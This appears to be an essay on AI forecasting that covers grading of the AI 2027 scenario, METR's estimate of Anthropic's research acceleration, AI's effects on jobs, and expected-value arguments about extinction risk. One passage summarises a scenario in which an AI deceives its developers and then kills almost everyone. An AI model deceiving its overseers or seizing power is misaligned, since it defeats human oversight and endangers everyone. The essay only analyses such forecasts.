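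A detailed scenario makes many predictions that can be checked. At least one will almost certainly turn out wrong, so a fair grader counts how many came true and notes how early or late they happened.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company, wrote his first AI scenario in August 2021. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes an imaginary 2022, then a 2023 that follows from it, and so on to 2026. He worked forward year by year to avoid a fault of most stories about the future, which start from a chosen ending and arrange events to reach it. He admitted making a lot of it up and expected reality to diverge quickly. He wrote that anyone who held that against him should produce an equally detailed scenario that they had written in 2021.

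More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which companies turned language models into chatbots, 2023 brought "insane" hype, China and the United States fought over chips, and AI assistants finally became useful in 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the scenario claim by claim and found that the technical forecasts had mostly held up, including one that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the political and cultural forecasts failed, including one of a surge in AI propaganda.

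Some of Kokotajlo's technical predictions were too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already close to that level in November 2022. The assistants he described for 2026 are also less capable than the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Still, this is one scenario by one person, and people went back to it partly because it had done well.

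### The argument and the two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *AI 2027* but put far more work into it. The five authors include Scott Alexander, the blogger who argues that AI safety is not a corporate plot. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

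The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and its argument has four steps:

1. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can write code and help with AI research, because that speeds up everything else it does.
2. By early 2027, AI does all of the company's coding, and it soon takes over the rest of the research.
3. AI researchers then build better AI researchers, so progress accelerates and reaches superintelligence within the year.
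4. A Chinese rival is close behind, which gives both the company and the US government a reason not to stop.

The third step is the most disputed. Automated researchers might speed up progress only briefly before they run short of computing power for experiments or easy-to-find ideas.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to systems that people can monitor, and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, predicts that even well-aligned AI would by default leave power with a few dozen technology oligarchs and US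 officials.

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the start of runaway progress moved from 2027 to 2028, and the others' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that events move that fast or faster. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because it "would be annoying to change".

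Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. The authors added a note to correct this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The misunderstanding was partly their fault, since they all thought 2027 was probably too early but still put it in the title.

### Grading the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events in February 2026. Some of their results:

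| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The clearest miss was the coding benchmark, where AI's score rose from 72% to only 74.5%, not the 85% in the scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that assistants would be able to order a meal but would struggle to attract regular users.

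For each quantitative prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65%. The average over individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%. In a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they explain that they averaged over categories instead because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

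The pace can be turned into dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding 21 months after publication, in January 2027, and becomes superintelligent by 33 months after publication, at the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, these events take longer:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

At 75% of the pace, they would arrive after 28 and 44 months, in August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and with that adjustment their February estimate became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

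This arithmetic assumes that the ratio measured in 2025 will still hold once AI does the research. Events in 2025 could not test that assumption, because the scenario's first year mostly extends existing trends, whereas 2027 depends on a feedback loop that had barely begun. Every prediction for 2025 could have been correct without runaway progress following.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, had already reached a similar result. It found that every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, and put progress "weeks, not months" behind the scenario. But the scenario was then less than six months old. If an event predicted to take four or five months takes a month longer, progress is running at about 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen well into 2028.

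### The mistaken graph and the timeline model

The team had also published a mathematical model to support its dates. It extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. An error in one of the graphs the team shared made its curve rise too fast. By early 2026, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory but 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. The first figure is the better guide to whether the team's reasoning was sound, but the forecast should be graded on the second, because it measures the curve the team published.

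The blogger titotal made the best-known outside criticism of the model in June 2025, objecting in particular to its use of curves that grow faster than exponentially. Suppose AI's time horizon takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

So the curve passes every possible milestone within five years, whether AI can now do hour-long tasks or only one-second tasks. Such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed 10%, though a reader may think it rests on measurements of AI.

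The authors later accepted a good part of this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, concedes that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should curve upwards, which can change the predicted date enormously. Lifland had never fully trusted the first model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. His own median was 2030, which he now thought looked closer to the truth.

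The new version added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date "independently". This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose the parameters for all three. In a note to the update, the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

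### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo's median dates show how the forecasts moved. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Start of runaway progress | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Start of runaway progress | 2028 |
| February 2026 | AI does all coding | 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces all human AI researchers | End of 2028 |
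| November 2026 | AI replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 |

The last change was the largest, and its main cause was a study by METR. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for this work.

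METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

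Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers, but METR was free to disclose the removal.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within five days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in the August grading AI's contribution to software research had been among the measures furthest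 behind.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a speed-up of that size is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every one. Staff there informally estimate twelve.

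The update says that all its authors now think it likely that AI able to replace every human AI researcher will arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model gave the earliest date, February 2027, but only after they discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. The model had given the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so it failed a test, and the few runs that did match are a doubtful guide to what happens next. The update lists possible reasons for the failure but reaches no firm conclusion.

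### Other readings of the speed-up

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist set it out in November 2026 in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public version of the index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement a year later.

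Other evidence fits this reading fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It claims that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, but its reasons are among the parts Anthropic removed.

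A second possibility is that one unusually good model distorts the trend. In the spring, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos was a single data point and that its results might come from an increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR has since ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well, which would still be a large acceleration.

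Even if METR is right, faster research today doesn't establish the third step of the scenario's argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. A doubling of research speed without extra computing power shows that computing shortages don't prevent the initial speed-up. They could still slow research later, when AI has multiplied research labour many times more and experiments have to wait for chips.

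In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) also criticizes people who were surprised by METR, pointing out that Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. He argues that forecasters who changed their predictions a lot in November had been mistaken before then.

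### When a new date is an honest one

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, but someone who keeps changing the date may never be proved wrong. Readers can better judge the changes by checking whether the forecaster publishes probabilities, gives reasons that others can examine, and makes errors in both directions.

The direction of revisions matters because a good forecaster can't predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later. If Kokotajlo had known in April 2025 that he would soon choose a later date, he should have chosen it then. A long run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is protecting the claim, as with Musk, who sets later deadlines as the old ones expire. Kokotajlo moved his dates later for well over a year and then earlier. His team's forecasts were too high for coding benchmarks, too low for revenue and far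 too low for AI's contribution to research.

The team also publishes its probabilities, parameters and worst misses, which is more than most company leaders do. Its stated reasons have been harder to assess since November because the most important one depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Two changes in August 2026 made the forecasts harder to refute. First, AI 2027 dropped some older predictions from its grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and reported a pace of 70–90%. Removing old items is reasonable for measuring current speed, but it also removed the scenario's clearest miss, so the rise from 65% should not be read entirely as an improvement in the forecast. Second, its dates would from then on apply only if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". If 2027 passes without automated researchers, a new law or a cautious company could serve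 as an excuse. To prevent this, AI 2027 would need to specify now how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

Another safeguard is to score every forecast for as long as it stood. Suppose someone says for a year that an event has a 50% chance of happening, then says 20% for a year and 60% for a final year. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.35. If it doesn't, they are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.22. Either way, the year at 20% still counts after the forecast changes to 60%. By the same rule, if AI does take over AI research in 2027, Kokotajlo will deserve credit for the date he gave in 2024 and a worse score for the one he gave in February 2026.

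## Predicting what AI can do and predicting what it will change

A capability is something an AI system can do under test, such as finding a tumour on a scan. An effect is a change outside the test, for example in how many people have jobs, how much they produce, or how hospitals and governments work. Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, accountants will still not know how long there will be work for them. Most of the forecasts graded so far were about capabilities, but the public mostly wants to know about effects, and speakers often switch between the two without saying so.

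A forecast of what AI will change usually combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of what would follow. Suppose a listener accepts Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, and thinks that if it arrives there is a 20% chance that half of all office jobs will be gone by 2030. The chance of both is 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%. Legg knows a great deal about AI capabilities, but that gives him no special insight into their effect on jobs.

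### Between the test and the workplace

A system that can do a task may still change very little, for several reasons:

- It may be unreliable. If software handles 90% of insurance claims correctly but can't pick out the other 10%, someone still has to check all of them.
- It may cost too much. Few customers would pay the computing bill for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to get one answer.
- Firms have to integrate it, which means connecting it to their records, changing their procedures and retraining staff.
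- Regulation may require a licensed person to do the work or sign it off.
- Somebody has to accept liability for its mistakes.
- Demand may grow when a service gets cheaper, so that as many people work in it as before, or more.
- Most jobs include other tasks besides the one in the test.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," as quoted by a radiology resident writing in The New Republic.

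The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was as well placed as anybody to predict that AI would take over diagnosis from images. His advice, which seemed to follow from that prediction, also depended on things outside his expertise, such as how hospitals hire and how many scans patients would need.

Image-reading systems did improve a great deal. The first results of a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, showed that AI support reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44%, and that doctors found at least as many cancers with it as without it. But the trial covered only one kind of scan, doctors were still involved, and the results came two years after the earlier of Hinton's two deadlines.

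Radiologists became harder to hire and better paid. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number working in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has grown by 55% since 2016.

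Several of the obstacles above help explain this. Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Who would be responsible for a diagnosis that a machine missed is unclear. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. AI tools have also made scans faster and cheaper to produce, so doctors order more of them.

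Rising demand alone can cancel out a large saving of labour. If reading images takes up 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that reading time, each case needs 80% as much work. But caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A hospital with that increase would need as many radiologists as before, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and meant only the analysis of images. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. That is a reasonable defence of his capability forecast, but it makes his advice to stop training radiologists look worse, because they do much more than analyse images. The number of radiologists has also risen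 so far, so he was wrong about the direction there. An ageing population and wider health insurance account for some of the increase, so AI may still have held it back a little.

Specialist training often takes five or six years, so a medical graduate who avoided radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's advice would have passed up a field that was still short of radiologists ten years later. The resident in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

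### Half of all entry-level office jobs

Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do and drew a conclusion about jobs from that, whereas Dario Amodei predicted the effect on jobs directly. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to judge that warning, which runs until May 2030, so critics who cite the radiologists against him are comparing a failed forecast with an open one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

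The warning will also be hard to grade in 2030 because it gives no probability, only "could", and does not define an entry-level job. It is also unclear whether "half" means half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would have existed without AI. An employer can eliminate a job by dismissing someone or by never advertising the vacancy, and layoff counts would miss the second case.

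### What happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. The researchers followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, according to ratings made with GPT-4.

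The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure comes from the ratio of these changes (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which means that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs. It does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them, since about half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

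These numbers allow a rough check on Amodei's pace. If young people's employment in exposed jobs kept falling at the same average rate, it would be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030. To halve by then, it would have to fall about four and a half times as fast from now on. That could happen, because AI is improving quickly and firms are still learning to use it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the study that the pattern was probably not an early effect of AI. The later data make some rival explanations harder to believe. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology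 firms and computer occupations are excluded. The declines are also concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, as one would expect if AI were a cause.

Studies in two other countries give different pictures:

| Country and measure | Ages | Period | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, employment | 22–25 | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
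| France, permanent hires | 21–29 | Nov 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, hiring rate | 15–29 | Six months before Nov 2022 and before Aug 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French result comes from the country's central bank and the business school HEC Paris. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* led with about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the most exposed occupations. This does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost, because departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. *Generative AI*, a summary of the study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, adds that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. These results are much worse news for people looking for a first job than for people who already have one.

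In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) quotes Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, on how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from those of US tariffs and sudden changes in immigration. Hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. The study's age group also includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, so it could miss a problem that mainly affects new graduates. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting highly exposed jobs than less exposed ones, but that the rise in unemployment risk began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

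There is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has made it harder for young people to start a career. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. Firms may use AI for some time before it changes much. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains.

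### More code than software

Programming should be one of the first fields to show large effects, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted AI tools early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

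The tools came in three generations. The first completes a line as the programmer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. Together they raised the number of commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save, by 180%. But the effect was smaller at each later stage of production:

| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
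|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. People still have to review the code, decide what to build and get it ready for users, and extra code is of little use until they do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version where the two count equally, the formula is:

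output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to only 1.21. Even an infinite amount of code raises it to just 1.26, because the first term disappears and the second is unchanged. Output can grow further only if people review faster or AI takes over the reviewing as well.

So Amodei's forecast about code could come true, as it did at Anthropic, without software output growing nearly as much. More new apps appeared in most of the four app stores in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The study may miss some of the benefit because it does not cover software that companies write for their own use and can measure quality only indirectly. The figure for releases also leaves out the third generation of tools because, as Eastwood explains in *AI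 boosts worker productivity*, those agents cannot release software themselves.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that effects will come slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI Snake Oil. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, adopting them, and restructuring organisations around the technology. Methods can improve very fast while restructuring is still limited by how quickly people and institutions change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

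Electricity is their classic example. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, with the machines laid out in the order of the work.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the opposing view, although he is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics. If automated AI research soon leads to superintelligence, a century of technological progress might take only a decade. Unlike with an electric motor, people could ask a sufficiently capable AI to redesign the factory.

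The disagreement depends on what causes the lag. If firms adopt AI slowly because skilled work is scarce, more capable AI would do that work. It could become cheaper and more reliable, connect itself to a firm's records and check its own code. New companies built around AI could also take customers from older ones that were slow to reorganise. But if the lag comes from decisions that people have to make, such as who may sign off a diagnosis, smarter machines would shorten it much less, and a five-year drug trial would still take five years. Radiology is held up by decisions of this kind, while software has few legal barriers and is held up mostly by the scarcity of skilled work. The small rise in releases is therefore some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, but only about tools that still leave the last stages to people.

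Reassurance from past cases usually depends on the same point. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, unless AI becomes AGI. Someone who accepts Legg's forecast can therefore agree with Herpfer about radiologists and still expect to lose their own job.

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers in superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. He may well be right about capabilities, but Hinton's forecast shows that someone can be right about where the technology is going and still be wrong about its effects, such as whether a profession will grow or shrink.

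### Whether a good record carries over

Hinton's expertise in neural networks did not extend to the market for doctors, and people who predict AI's capabilities well may not predict its effects as well. Nardo argued in December 2026 that those who predicted capabilities well did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and they offer few such trends. For example, no trend shows whether job losses will cause a populist backlash or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

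Kokotajlo's scenarios are Nardo's main evidence. The 2021 scenario predicted that propaganda would surge, that the internet would split into separate ideological versions, that censorship and personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles, and that AI would shift people's political views. Nardo counts all of these as misses. Most of them depend on one idea, that AI would be very good at controlling what people believe, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. *AI 2027* contains a newer miss that doesn't depend on this idea. It predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

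If Nardo is right, listeners should check whether a forecaster has a record of accurate predictions on the same subject. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take his dates for automated research seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe his predictions about governments. By the same reasoning, superforecasters may deserve more weight on laws and elections than their poor record of predicting AI skills suggests.

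The effects of AI do not always fall short of forecasts. By the end of 2025, AI revenue was almost twice what even AI enthusiasts had forecast. That fits poorly with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. However, customers may be paying partly in the hope of gains they have not yet had, as many of the French firms seem to be.

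## What momentous stakes add to an uncertain forecast

Human extinction would be the largest effect AI could have, and nobody has a track record of predicting anything like it. People who worry about it often argue that they don't need an exact forecast, because even a small chance of an immense loss justifies costly precautions. Homeowners reason the same way when they buy fire insurance, although most houses never burn down.

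### A small chance multiplied by eight billion

As a rule for decisions, the argument is to take a precaution if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides two well-known values for p. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report its median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. With eight billion lives at stake, the expected deaths are:

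- 0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million
- 0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million

A precaution that removed a hundredth of the risk would therefore be worth about 300,000 lives by the superforecasters' estimate and 2.4 million by the experts'. Suppose a government will spend up to $1 million to save a life, which is much less than American agencies usually assume. Whether it should pay for the precaution depends on the price:

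| Cost of removing a hundredth of the risk | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $5 trillion | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the difference affects the decision only if the price is between about $300 billion and $2.4 trillion. A government considering a $100 billion programme doesn't need to know which group is right.

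The decision does depend on r, which people discuss much less than p. If the same programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $30 billion by the superforecasters' estimate, which is less than it would cost. Nobody has measured r for any AI policy, and it could be negative if a policy backfires.

Someone who is unsure about p should use their average value for it, which can be far above their best guess. If they think the risk is 90% likely to be 0.1% and 10% likely to be 20%, the average is 2.09%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That warning is fair as a point about what the world is probably like, but anyone who must pay for a precaution before finding out what it is like still needs the average.

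### Why the stakes don't raise the probability

Higher stakes lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, which is 0.125% for the $100 billion programme. They are not evidence that the actual probability is above that threshold, just as a bigger jackpot does not make a lottery ticket more likely to win. Describing how terrible extinction would be therefore does not answer doubts about how likely it is. Someone who believes the chance is 3% but tells the public that AI will kill everyone is spreading hype, even if the precautions they want are sensible.

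Scott Alexander does try to establish the probability separately from the stakes. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Alexander (2026) argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to think improvement will stop just short of human level. Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

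Alexander has a better record than Pinker of predicting capabilities. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome their failures at basic arithmetic, and they soon did. But whether a machine that surpasses people at most things would kill them depends on what it would try to do and whether people could stop it. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is much weaker evidence about those questions than about capabilities.

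### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are "feelings dressed up as numbers" and should not guide policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no reference class for extinction by AI.
- Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids with physics and data on small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
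- Forecasters can ask for trust because of their track record, but a good record on elections doesn't show that they can judge extinction.

Extrapolating from the harm AI has already done doesn't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but that the trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

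The spread of estimates supports Narayanan and Kapoor. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) covers a 22-person follow-up to the tournament, held partly to find out why a concerned group and a sceptical group disagreed so much. In a debate published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave an even lower number than the sceptical group had, but he later wrote that he had made it up on the spot.

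| Who | Probability of extinction or "doom" from AI | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.01%, no date | 800,000 |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% by 2100 | 8 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 30 million |
| AI experts | 3% by 2100 | 240 million |
| Alexander | 20–33%, no date | 1.6–2.7 billion |
| Concerned group | 25% by 2100 | 2 billion |

A disagreement this wide would change most decisions. The estimates may also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended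 a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously.

Track records can't easily show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier penalty is about 0.01², or 0.0001. A thousand such exaggerations would add up to a smaller penalty than one failed forecast of 65%. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show by Brier score that this forecaster is worse than one without that habit.

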